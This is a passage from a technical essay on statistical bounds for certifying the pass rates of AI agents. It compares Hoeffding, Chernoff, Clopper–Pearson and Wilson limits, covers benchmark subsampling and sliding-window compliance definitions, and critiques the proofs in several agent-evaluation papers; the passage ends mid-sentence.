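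A tester with a fixed budget can calculate the margin it allows. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, n runs suffice for a margin of about 2.3/√n. At $0.15 per run, $1,000 buys 6,666 runs, which gives a margin of 0.028. At $5 per run, it buys only 200 runs, and the margin of 0.16 is larger than the 0.15 between a threshold of 0.85 and a perfect pass rate. Stopping early when the results are clear can save money.

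Bhardwaj proposes several other ways to cut the cost of testing, but not all of them work for a pass-rate certificate. One is to reuse recorded runs, so that the tester pays only for scoring them. This is valid for a certificate if the runs come from the same version of the agent and form a random sample of its work. Another is to replace most runs with runs of a cheaper model that behaves similarly. In his worked example, this is part of a package that cuts a bill from $750 to $11.10. With this substitution, a certificate for the expensive agent would depend on an assumption about how closely the two models' pass rates agree.

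He also compares behavioral "fingerprints", such as token and step counts, and reports that they detected changes 86% of the time when pass/fail tests detected none. Every agent in that experiment passed every run, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. Fingerprints can alert a developer to a change in behavior, but they do not replace the runs needed to show that p is at least θ.

### How much of a benchmark a decision needs

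Someone choosing between two agents may only want to know whether running part of a benchmark would lead to the same choice as running all of it. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied this using complete published results from four benchmarks. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the results task by task in random order, at least 500 times, and applied a rule with three possible outcomes: one agent beat the other by a required amount, it did not, or the comparison was unresolved. The rule allowed a conclusion only if at least 95% of resamples of the observed tasks agreed with it. It also required every group of tasks, such as those from one software project, to appear roughly in proportion to its size.

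Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if the rule made at most 5% errors in each direction, met the grouping requirement and left no more than a quarter of comparisons unresolved. When the question was simply which agent scored higher, the answers varied widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating everyday apps through code) | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
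| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | about 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 300 | more than 95% |

The rule seldom reached wrong conclusions, but it often couldn't reach one. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, it met its error targets but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. A low error rate alone can be misleading, because a rule can achieve it by deciding only the easy cases.

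Ranking agents is difficult partly because the margins between them can be small. On SWE-bench Lite, the share needed fell to 55% when one agent had to lead by more than 5 percentage points, and to 35% when it had to lead by more than 10. Two nearly equal agents are hard to rank, but it is easy to establish that neither leads by 10 points. Relaxing the grouping requirement by one task per group also reduced the share of SWE-bench Lite needed to rank the agents with no minimum lead, to 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, the share stayed at 90% whatever lead was required, and Huang links the late decisions there to variation between tasks and software projects.

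Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never covered the three service areas in the required proportions. In both comparisons where one agent's true lead was more than 10 points, the cheap tasks led to the wrong conclusion. A company that tested its refund agent on the quickest requests would risk the same error.

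These percentages describe how well results on part of a fixed list predict the result on the whole list, for the agents in Huang's records. They do not bound the error on future tasks, and resampling does not provide a guarantee like that of Hoeffding's inequality. Huang also tried a rule based on the Hoeffding–Serfling inequality, a version for samples drawn without replacement from a finite list, whose margin of error shrinks as fewer tasks remain untested. He tested it at 25%, 50% and 75% of each benchmark, and it was sufficient only for AppWorld, at 75%.

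## Sharper bounds for pass and fail data

Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4 in every run, but at a pass rate of 0.90 the variance is only 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The number of runs a test needs grows roughly in proportion to the variance, so a tester who applies Hoeffding's inequality to a good agent does extra runs to cover chance variation that doesn't occur. The Chernoff bound, the Clopper–Pearson limit and the Wilson interval avoid many of these extra runs because they use the fact that the pass rate determines the variance of pass and fail data.

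### The Chernoff bound

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality replaces the expected value of an exponential with an upper limit that suits any score between 0 and 1. For a pass/fail run the expected value is easy to calculate exactly: E[exp(s·rᵢ)] = 1 − p + p·exp(s). Keeping this expression and choosing the best s gives the Chernoff bound. If the observed pass rate p̂ is above θ, an agent with a true rate of θ or less does at least that well with probability at most

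exp(−n · KL(p̂‖θ))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two coins with pass rates a and b is

KL(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The KL divergence measures how poorly the second coin fits results typical of the first. For the refund agent, KL(0.90‖0.85) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15), or about 0.0109. Multiplying by 200 runs gives 2.18, and exp(2.18) is about 9, so an agent with a true rate of 0.90 is about nine times as likely to pass exactly 180 of 200 runs as one with a rate of 0.85. The reciprocal, 11%, is the Chernoff bound on the probability that an agent with a true rate of 0.85 passes at least 180 runs. Hoeffding's bound on that probability is 37%, and the true value is about 2.5%.

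Setting the bound equal to α and solving for the number of runs gives n = ln(1/α)/KL(p̂‖θ). At α = 0.05, certifying a threshold of θ = 0.85 from an observed pass rate of p̂ = 0.90 takes about 275 runs, compared with 600 under Hoeffding's inequality.

The Chernoff bound is never worse than Hoeffding's because of Pinsker's inequality, which for two coins is KL(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)². As a function of a, with b fixed, the divergence and its slope are both 0 at a = b. Its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4 because a(1 − a) is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the divergence is therefore at least 2(a − b)². Substituting 2(p̂ − θ)² for the divergence turns the Chernoff bound into Hoeffding's. The two bounds are almost the same near one half. For example, an observed rate of 0.55 certifies a threshold of 0.50 after 599 runs with the Chernoff bound and 600 with Hoeffding's.

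The lower limit is the smallest rate q for which KL(p̂‖q) ≤ ln(1/α)/n. No formula gives q directly, but a computer can find it quickly. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) uses this limit to test whether an agent understands a subject. It defines understanding partly as reaching a passing grade on randomly drawn questions. An average score of 0.90 on 1,000 questions gives a 95% lower limit of 0.875, compared with 0.861 from Hoeffding's bound. The paper's scores can take any value from 0 to 1, and the bound still holds for them, although its formula comes from coin flips, which have only two outcomes.

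### The Clopper–Pearson limit

A tester can also use the binomial distribution directly instead of an exponential bound. Suppose the agent passes s of n runs. For any candidate pass rate, the binomial formula gives the probability of s or more passes, which increases with the rate. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit is the rate at which this probability reaches α. At any lower rate, the probability is below α, so a test at level α would reject that rate.

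Statistical software computes the limit as a quantile of the beta distribution:

L = the α-quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1)

If s is 0, the limit is 0. A two-sided interval uses α/2 for its lower end and the corresponding calculation for its upper end.

To check a certificate, the tester only needs the binomial probability at the threshold pass rate. An agent with p = 0.85 passes at least 179 of 200 runs 4.2% of the time and at least 178 runs 6.5% of the time, so with α = 0.05 the rule requires at least 179 passes. Agents with lower pass rates reach 179 less often, so the probability of certifying an agent whose pass rate is 0.85 or lower is at most 4.2%. This argument uses no approximation and holds for any number of runs.

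The rule leaves the remaining 0.8 percentage points of α unused because passes come in whole numbers. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recover them by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of passes. The limit then falls between the Clopper–Pearson limits for the observed count and for one more pass, and its error probability is exactly α. They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a cup into a sink. After a change to its surroundings that they expected to be harmless, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, and they report a lower limit of 0.641, compared with 0.640 from Clopper–Pearson. A random number near 1 would have raised the limit to almost 0.66 for the same trials.

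This is awkward for a certificate, because two testers with identical data could reach different verdicts. The choice between Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding matters more in an example from Vincent and colleagues, where a user requires a 60% success rate. With 38 successes in 50 runs, both of their exact limits exceed 60%, but Hoeffding's limit is 0.587 and the Chernoff limit is 0.596.

### A perfect record

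The calculation is simplest when every run passes. An agent with true pass rate θ passes n runs in a row with probability θⁿ. Requiring θⁿ ≤ α gives

n ≥ ln α / ln θ

The Chernoff bound gives the same answer, since KL(1‖θ) = ln(1/θ). Hoeffding's inequality requires many more runs, and the difference grows as the threshold approaches 1:

| Threshold (θ) | Straight passes needed (α = 0.05) | Hoeffding |
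|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19 | 67 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The number of runs needed is about 3/(1 − θ), where 1 − θ is the allowed failure rate. Making that rate ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many runs, compared with a hundred times as many under Hoeffding's inequality.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham need a sharper bound for the second half of their definition, which says that an agent that understands a subject almost never gives a ridiculous answer. They allow a rate of 0.00052. To certify that rate, the perfect-record formula requires 5,760 questions without a ridiculous answer. They say Hoeffding's bound requires more than ten million, but they leave the 2 out of the slack term √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), and the correct figure is about 5.5 million. If people must grade the answers at $10 each, the 10,000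 questions they suggest as a rule of thumb would cost $100,000.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent with a true pass rate of 0.98 should qualify, but it passes 59 runs in a row only 30% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, it would need a pass rate of about 0.998. A tester can instead allow some failures and certify 0.95 with 93 runs if one failure is allowed, or 124 if two are. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because starting with 59 runs and extending the test to 93 after a single failure would give an agent with a true pass rate of exactly 0.95 a 7.5% chance of a certificate.

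### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval also asks which true rates are compatible with the observed one, but it replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Its lower limit is

L = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit and 1.96 for a two-sided interval. The formula looks complicated because it takes the variance at the candidate rate rather than at p̂. Comparing the limit with a threshold is simpler: L ≥ θ exactly when p̂ exceeds θ by at least z√(θ(1 − θ)/n). The textbook normal interval uses p̂(1 − p̂) in place of θ(1 − θ), which is why it shrinks to a point after a perfect record. Wilson's interval does not.

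The Wilson interval's coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, is only approximately the stated 95%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 observations with true rates from 0.50 to 0.95. With 11 observations and a true rate of 0.95, the Wilson interval's coverage was just under 90%. Clopper–Pearson's coverage was almost always above 95%. The one-sided Wilson limit certifies a threshold of 0.95 after 52 straight passes, seven fewer than the exact rule. An agent with a true rate of 0.95 has a 6.9% chance of passing 52 straight runs, which is above the allowed 5% certification error.

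Guides to AI evaluation nevertheless tend to recommend the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for practical use. It warns against the textbook interval, whose nominal 95% version covered the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations in one of the paper's experiments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, rates intervals by a score that combines coverage with width. Wilson and a Bayesian method called the Jeffreys interval did best on simulated pass/fail data, and the package uses Wilson by default.

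These recommendations suit someone who reports many scores and wants narrow intervals that are right about 95% of the time on average. Budde and colleagues reject the Wilson interval for model checking because they require coverage to reach the stated level at every true rate. A certificate needs this stricter standard because good coverage at other pass rates doesn't help a company with a borderline agent.

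### All the limits on 180 of 200

The refund agent's 180 passes in 200 runs give the following 95% lower limits. The last two columns show how many passes each method requires to certify a threshold of 0.85 with its one-sided limit, and how often a borderline agent gets that many.

| Method | One-sided limit | Two-sided limit | Passes required | Borderline agent certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.8135 | 0.8040 | 188 | 0.007% |
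| Chernoff | 0.8403 | 0.8328 | 182 | 0.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.8580 | 0.8498 | 179 | 4.2% |
| Wilson | 0.8596 | 0.8506 | 179 | 4.2% |
| Textbook normal | 0.8651 | 0.8584 | 178 | 6.5% |

The Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds don't certify the agent with either a one-sided or a two-sided limit. The textbook interval does, but its rule has an error rate above the allowed 5%. Clopper–Pearson and Wilson both certify the agent with the one-sided limit, and for this number of runs they require the same number of passes.

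For the two-sided interval, Wilson's lower end is just above 0.85 and Clopper–Pearson's is just below it. Clopper–Pearson allows an error of 2.5% at each end, but an agent with a true pass rate of exactly 0.85 passes 180 or more runs in 2.55% of tests, which is slightly over that limit. One more pass would have raised Clopper–Pearson's lower end above 0.85.

### AgentAssay's verdict rule

This disagreement affects Bhardwaj's verdict rule in *AgentAssay*, which uses the two-sided Wilson interval and returns PASS for these 200 runs. His soundness theorem limits the risk of a false PASS to α, but its short proof assumes a coverage guarantee that the Wilson interval doesn't have. The full proof in the appendix uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, with the comment that Wilson provides similar coverage. That proof therefore covers a different rule from the one he defines, and a rule based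 on the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval would return INCONCLUSIVE on his example.

At this threshold the mismatch does little harm. The two-sided interval is designed for an error of 2.5% on each side, and only one side can produce a false PASS. The actual risk is 2.55%, about half the 5% that the theorem allows. However, the theorem's 5% bound can fail in very small tests. With θ = 0.50, four passes in four runs earn a PASS because Wilson's lower limit is 0.51. An agent just below the threshold passes all four runs about 6.2% of the time, which exceeds the bound.

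The FAIL verdict has a larger problem at very high thresholds. Suppose θ = 0.999 and the agent fails once in 100 runs. The upper end of the Wilson interval is about 0.998, so the verdict is FAIL. An agent with a true pass rate of exactly 0.999 fails at least once in 9.5% of such tests, nearly twice the nominal error rate. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.9997, which gives INCONCLUSIVE, a more sensible verdict after one failure.

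The theorem subtracts a tolerance from θ, about 0.07 for 200 runs. This is unnecessary because the Clopper–Pearson argument bounds the chance of certifying any agent whose pass rate is below θ, even slightly.

A tester can repair the rule by using a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit at each end, each with the full α, as with Hoeffding's limits. For 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower limit becomes 0.858. The verdict remains PASS, and the proof applies to this verdict.

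### When the margin is larger than the effect

Cautious bounds can also prevent researchers from confirming a real effect. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents still solve a task when the surrounding code is rewritten without changing what it does, for example by swapping the branches of an if-statement. The researchers paired each of four models with each of two control programs, and gave the resulting eight agents 54 software repair tasks. Each agent attempted each task 20 times in its original form and once on each of 20 random rewrites, for 17,280 runs in all.

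The average success rate fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, control program and benchmark. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the mini-SWE agent program on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Bootstrap intervals excluded zero in six combinations. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7 to 8 points for these averages, so, as Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge, it would not establish a drop in any of the 16 combinations.

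The paper calls these margins exact because they hold at every sample size, but they are not as narrow as possible. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4 in every run, even on tasks that an agent nearly always solves. Clopper–Pearson would be tighter for a single success rate, but it doesn't extend simply to a difference between two rates, let alone to an average of such differences over many tasks. The paper mentions better exact options. One is to use bounds that adapt to the observed variance. Another is a permutation test, which compares the observed drop with the drops that arise when the labels "original" and "rewritten" are shuffled.

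The six significant results therefore depend on approximate intervals. Mahmud and colleagues note that these may be somewhat too narrow, because a task whose 20 runs all succeed or all fail adds no variation when the runs are resampled. A modest increase from 20 to 26 runs per task in each condition would have helped, bringing the Hoeffding margin on SWE-bench Pro to just under 6.7 points. The margin for a drop on a single task was 39 points, which is far too wide to be useful.

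### Choosing a bound

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for pass/fail data, both when the number of runs is fixed and when the user specifies a precision. In the second case, the software can calculate in advance how many runs will be enough, because the interval is widest when half the runs pass. For a precision of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, that number is 9,701, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. The number falls by almost half even though the variance at that pass rate is 1/4, so the variance assumption isn't the only reason Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs. Near a pass rate of 0.90, about 3,600 runs would be enough.

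A tester who doesn't know the rate can use part of α for a rough estimate, then plan the main test for the worst rate still compatible with that estimate. Budde and colleagues describe this two-step method as sound. They also mention intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson's and equally safe, but these are complicated to program and slow to compute.

Their advice builds on a survey in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), which studied systems with unknown transition probabilities. The standard practice was to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each transition. The paper's improvements cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100, although part of that came from using the structure of the system. In one of its examples, a die has not shown a particular face in five rolls. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.55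 on the probability of that face, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.45.

For the refund agent, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the best choice. A test of 420 runs that requires 370 passes keeps the certification error below 5%, and it fails to certify the agent about 9% of the time if the agent's true pass rate is 0.90. The Hoeffding rule needed 1,100 runs for a similar miss probability. At $0.15 per run, the cost falls from $165 to $63.

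Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it works with graded scores, which Clopper–Pearson and Wilson do not. The Chernoff bound also works with graded scores and is tighter, so the advantage of Hoeffding's inequality is mainly convenience. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to a fixed list of requests with different pass rates, whereas the binomial formula behind Clopper–Pearson assumes that every run has the same pass rate.

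Hoeffding's bound is also the easiest to plan with. A tester can find the required number of runs with a pocket calculator, while the exact methods need software and a search over possible counts. The slack is a short formula that doesn't depend on the observed rate, so an author can add it to other error terms in a longer proof and solve for n at the end. This makes the bound useful for theorems about agents, even when Clopper–Pearson would give a tester a better final certificate.

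## What it means for a rate to hold over a sliding window

A true pass rate is an average, so it can stay high even if the agent does badly for a stretch. In the opening example of *AgentAssay*, an agent routes customer support tickets and gets 93% right on Monday. By Wednesday the provider has silently updated the language model, the agent gets 71% right, and the company finds out from a surge of complaints. If the agent had handled 800 tickets at 93% and 200 at 71%, its overall rate would have been 88.6%, still above a threshold of 85%.

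Users who worry about such stretches may want the rate to hold over windows. A window of length k is k consecutive runs that the user judges by their combined pass rate. A sliding window moves forward one run at a time, so with k = 50 it covers runs 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on. A test of n runs contains n − k + 1 overlapping windows, so 200 runs contain 151 windows of length 50.

### Two definitions with the same name

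Two papers from early 2026 by the same author propose a criterion called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, but they give the three letters different meanings.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, introduced the criterion in February for agents that work under a contract, which is a list of conditions that software checks at every step. Hard constraints, such as never revealing personal data, must always hold. Soft constraints, such as keeping a professional tone, may fail briefly if the agent repairs the failure. The soft compliance score at a step is the share of soft constraints that hold there. Among sessions that start in a permitted state, the agent must meet two requirements:

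- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever soft compliance falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

A session is a complete interaction, so it corresponds to one run. For a financial advice agent, Bhardwaj suggests p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3.

*AgentAssay*, which followed in March, attributes its version to the same framework. In that version, an agent satisfies the contract if its observed success rate over k consecutive observations exceeds p while its behavioral drift score stays below δ.

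| Letter | *Agent Behavioral Contracts* | *AgentAssay* |
|---|---|---|
| p | Lowest allowed probability that a session meets each requirement | Rate that the observed results in a window must exceed |
| δ | Share of soft constraints that may fail without needing repair | Upper limit on the drift score |
| k | Steps allowed for a repair within one session | Number of consecutive observations in the window |

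*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) restates the February definition unchanged. It also rejects a different misreading, that soft compliance may never drop more than δ below 1. That condition is stricter than the definition because it leaves no time for repairs.

The session definition from February does not address the ticket agent's problem. Its probabilities stay the same when the sessions are reordered, so it cannot distinguish failures spread over a month from failures on a single Wednesday. It is also more lenient within a session than it may seem, because an agent allowed three steps for each repair can be out of compliance for three steps, comply for one, and repeat this until the session ends on a compliant step.

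### Certifying the session definition

Each session gives two yes-or-no outcomes: whether all hard constraints held throughout, and whether the agent repaired every soft violation in time. The tester can therefore treat each outcome like the pass/fail episodes in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* and apply the usual bounds, with p from the session definition as the threshold θ.

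The tester certifies the agent only if the lower limits for both outcomes reach θ. Each limit can use the full α. If the agent falls short of the specification, at least one of its two true rates is below θ. The tester can then issue a false certificate only if the lower limit for that rate exceeds its true value, which happens with probability at most α regardless of the results for the other outcome. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* divides α among several requirements with a Bonferroni (union bound) adjustment. That division is necessary if each requirement gets its own certificate, but not if a single certificate is issued only when all of them are met.

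Suppose the refund agent breaks no hard constraint in 195 of 200 sessions and repairs every soft violation within three steps in 180. The Clopper–Pearson rule requires at least 179 successes for θ = 0.85 and α = 0.05, so the tester can certify each requirement separately. To certify that 85% of sessions meet both requirements, the tester would have to count the sessions that meet both.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* gives 18,445 as the number of sessions that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a precision of ±0.01. Certifying that a rate meets a threshold can require far fewer. For the suggested threshold of 0.99, 299 sessions are enough if none has a failure of either kind. The paper's main experiment ran 30 six-turn sessions per model under the contract, and GPT-5.2 broke no hard constraint in any of them. If those sessions were independent draws, this record would certify a rate of 0.90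 for the hard requirement, but not 0.99.

Average compliance does not determine how many sessions meet the hard requirement. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average hard compliance of 0.946, with an average of 1.93 hard violations per session. These averages could come from about two violations in every session, in which case no session would meet the requirement, or from a few sessions containing nearly all the violations, in which case most sessions would meet it.

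Session length also affects the pass rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* gives the example of an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps. It completes 100 steps without a violation 36.6% of the time. If it also repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance of an unrepaired violation at any one step is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so by the union bound the session succeeds with probability at least 1 − 100 × 0.0005 = 0.95. This bound falls linearly with session length, and Bhardwaj describes the change as turning exponential decay into linear decay. But if unrepaired violations are also independent between steps, the exact probability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. It is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%, at 100 steps and 37% at 2,000 steps, where the bound is zero.

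The assumed repair rate is also too high for some models. In the paper's 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time, but Llama 3.3 70B recovered only 50% of the time and Mistral Large 3 only 17%. A certificate based on six-turn sessions therefore should not be extended to 100-step sessions.

### The rate in a window and the true rate

The window definition from *AgentAssay* applies to observed results, so an unchanged agent can satisfy it in one window and fail it in the next. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.95 has an observed rate below 0.90 (fewer than 18 passes) in about 7.5% of windows of 20 runs. The definition requires the rate to exceed the limit, which matters in short windows. If the limit is 0.90, the agent needs 19 passes, because 18 in 20 is exactly 0.90. It gets fewer than 19 in 26% of windows.

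Requiring a pass rate in a window is stricter than requiring the same true rate. To reach 0.85 in a window of 50 runs, an agent needs 43 passes. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.85 gets that many in only 52% of windows. To do so in 95% of windows, an agent needs a true rate of about 0.92.

A user who writes "at least 85% in every 50 runs" may mean either the agent's true rate or its observed rate. The true rate matters if the user is worried that the agent might get worse for a while, and the observed rate in a window is then only a noisy measurement of it. The observed rate itself matters if the user needs to limit failures, for example because staff can correct only seven bad refunds per 50 runs. In that case, the agent's true rate has to be far enough above 85% to allow for bad luck.

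### The slack for one window

To find out how low a window can fall by chance, the tester first sets the window error, α_w, which is the highest probability of a low window that the user will accept from luck alone. For a window of k independent runs, Hoeffding's slack then has the same form as for a test, with k in place of n and α_w in place of α:

ε = √(ln(1/α_w)/(2k))

For k = 50 and α_w = 0.05, the slack is 0.173, so the pass rate in a window from a borderline agent falls below 0.85 − 0.173 = 0.677 at most 5% of the time. A window meets this limit if at least 34 of its 50 runs pass.

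The binomial distribution gives a tighter limit. A borderline agent gets fewer than 38 passes in 3.0% of windows of 50, and fewer than 39 in 6.3%, so the highest limit with an error of at most 5% is 38. Hoeffding's limit of 34 is so cautious that the agent falls below it only about once in 1,500 windows. The gap is smaller in longer windows, as a share of their length:

| Window length (k) | Hoeffding slack | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit |
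|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.274 | 12 passes | 14 passes |
| 50 | 0.173 | 34 passes | 38 passes |
| 100 | 0.122 | 73 passes | 79 passes |

All the limits in this table are for a true pass rate of 0.85 and α_w = 0.05.

As with a test, Hoeffding's bound is too loose to support a requirement of 0.85 with fewer than 67 runs. By the exact calculation above, however, a true rate of about 0.92 is enough for a window of 50.

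Both methods apply only to a single window that the tester fixes in advance, such as the next 50 runs. Someone who picks the worst window of the month after seeing the results has in effect examined every window, so neither method applies to it.

### From a PASS to a window guarantee

Proposition 3.4 in *AgentAssay* connects a test verdict to the window definition. Suppose an agent earns a PASS at threshold θ in a test of n runs, and the window is no longer than the test. According to the proposition, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent then satisfies the window definition with a limit that is lower than θ by at most a fixed multiple of 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve that maximum reduction. Bhardwaj concludes that test results "can directly certify contract compliance".

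The full proof, in the appendix, starts from the soundness theorem. According to that theorem, after a PASS the true pass rate is at least θ minus a small tolerance, with probability 1 − α. This misreads α as a probability about agents that have already passed, and the proof carries over the same error. The tester can avoid it by making the claim about the whole procedure, before any run takes place.

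The proof then takes a window of k runs from inside the test and applies the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a slack of √(ln(2/α)/(2k)), or 0.192 for k = 50. This is correct for one window in a fixed position, but the conclusion is about any window in the test, and the bound is less likely to hold for all windows at once than for each one separately. For example, a borderline agent gets fewer than 38 passes in 3.0% of windows of 50. A test of 200 runs contains four non-overlapping windows of that length, and the chance that at least one of them has fewer than 38 passes is already 11.5%. Covering all 151 windows requires a correction for their number.

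Next, the proof multiplies the two probabilities to get (1 − α)². That would require the verdict and the window to be independent, and they are not, because the verdict depends partly on the window's runs. The proof ends with 1 − 2α, which the union bound gives without assuming independence. Bhardwaj adds that adjusting α by a factor of 2 restores the stated confidence. But running the test at α/2 makes the verdict rule stricter, and 180 passes in 200 runs would then be INCONCLUSIVE.

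The last step adds the two losses, one of order 1/√n from uncertainty about the true rate and one of order 1/√k from chance variation within the window. Since k is at most n, the total is of order 1/√k. This matches the proof but not the proposition, which gives 1/√n.

The proposition is false as stated, so the problem goes beyond notation. Consider a test of 20,000 runs with θ = 0.85, for which the theorem's tolerance is only 0.007. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 is almost certain to earn a PASS. If the loss were about 0.007, a window of 50 runs would have a pass rate of at least 0.843 with 95% probability. But this agent gets 42 passes or fewer, a rate of at most 0.84, in about 12% of windows. A larger constant in front of 1/√n would not help, since a longer test would shrink the loss again. More test runs reduce the uncertainty about the true rate, but they do not reduce the random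 variation in a window of 50 runs.

A PASS can support the original session definition more directly if the evaluator examines the complete record of each session. For contracts, the evaluator in *AgentAssay* judges the agent's output, which may not reveal a violation that occurred midway through the session, such as opening the wrong customer's record. With the complete record, the tester could score the hard and soft outcomes separately. Two valid PASS verdicts, one for each, would then certify the session definition without any argument about windows.

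### Pass/fail results do not determine the drift score

The proof of Proposition 3.4 also omits the second half of the window definition, which requires the drift score to stay below δ. None of its calculations use δ.

The drift score has two parts. One is the compliance gap, the weighted share of constraints that the agent is breaking. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent actions and those in a reference session, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues give default weights of 0.6 for the compliance gap and 0.4 for the actions, so an agent that breaks no constraint can have any drift score from 0 to 0.4.

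Suppose half of the refund agent's actions in the reference session are order lookups and half are refunds. After an update, it finds every order with a search tool instead of the lookup tool, and all its refunds are still correct. The divergence is 0.5, so the drift score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. With a limit of δ = 0.10, the agent fails the window definition despite a perfect pass rate.

Published results give little idea of how large the action part is in practice. In the main experiment of *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, the average drift score of each of the seven models equals its compliance gap (1 minus the average of its hard and soft compliance), to within rounding. Mistral Large 3, for example, had a hard compliance of 0.882 and a soft compliance of 0.810, which average 0.846, and its drift score was 0.154. With the default weights, this would require the action part to equal the compliance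 gap for every model, so the reported scores more likely reflect only broken constraints.

To certify the complete window definition, a tester can treat each window as a single trial. The window succeeds if its pass rate exceeds the limit and the drift score stays below δ throughout. If the windows do not overlap and are independent, the bounds for pass/fail data apply to them as they do to runs. Certifying that at least 95% of windows succeed would take 59 successful windows in a row, or 2,950 runs for k = 50. This method takes many runs, but it covers the drift score and does not require the runs within a window to be independent.

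### Past windows and future windows

The window in the proof of Proposition 3.4 lies inside the test, where the results are already known. The tester needs no inequality, because they can count the passes in each of the 151 windows and report the lowest count.

For the refund agent, the proof gives a weaker bound than simple arithmetic does. With n = 200 and k = 50, the losses are about 0.069 and 0.192, so the rate in a window is at least 0.589 with 90% confidence. But the agent passed 180 of the 200 runs, so even if all 20 failures fell within one window of 50, that window would still contain 30 passes, a rate of 0.60. This second bound is certain and requires no assumption about how the runs were produced.

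The order of runs in a test may not mean much. If the tester draws requests at random and processes them in parallel, "consecutive" describes only the order in which someone listed the results. Windows matter in deployment, where runs follow one another in time and users care about the next 50. A bound is informative there because those runs haven't happened yet. If the agent's true rate is at least 0.85, the next 50 runs will include at least 38 passes with at least 97% probability. A tester who knows only that the agent has a certificate must also allow for the chance that the certificate is false.

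This prediction assumes that the agent stays the same, so it can't protect against a silent update like the one that worsened the ticket agent's results on Wednesday, but it can help detect one. Suppose the company raises an alarm when a block of 50 tickets contains fewer than 38 correct ones. At a true rate of 0.93, that almost never happens. At 0.71, it happens in about 73% of blocks, so the company would probably notice the drop within the first 50 tickets after the update. The limit still has to allow for repeated checks, because even an unchanged agent will eventually have a window below it if the company watches for long enough.

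## Checking many windows at once

A limit of 38 passes in 50 runs allows for bad luck in one window chosen in advance. A sequence of 200 runs contains 151 overlapping windows of that length. For a borderline refund agent, any given window has fewer than 38 passes only 3% of the time, but roughly 30% of 200-run sequences include at least one such window, so a guarantee that covers every window needs a lower limit.

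### The union bound over windows

For one window of k independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a pass rate ε or more below the true rate p to exp(−2kε²). A sequence of n runs contains m = n − k + 1 windows, and the union bound adds up their chances:

P(at least one of the m windows falls ε or more below p) ≤ m · exp(−2kε²)

Setting the right side equal to the window error α_w and solving for the slack gives

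ε = √(ln(m/α_w)/(2k))

This is the slack for one window with an m inside the logarithm. Neighboring windows share most of their runs, so they are far from independent, but the union bound holds however the windows depend on each other. Only the runs have to be independent. With α_w = 0.05 and a true pass rate of 0.85, the formula gives these limits:

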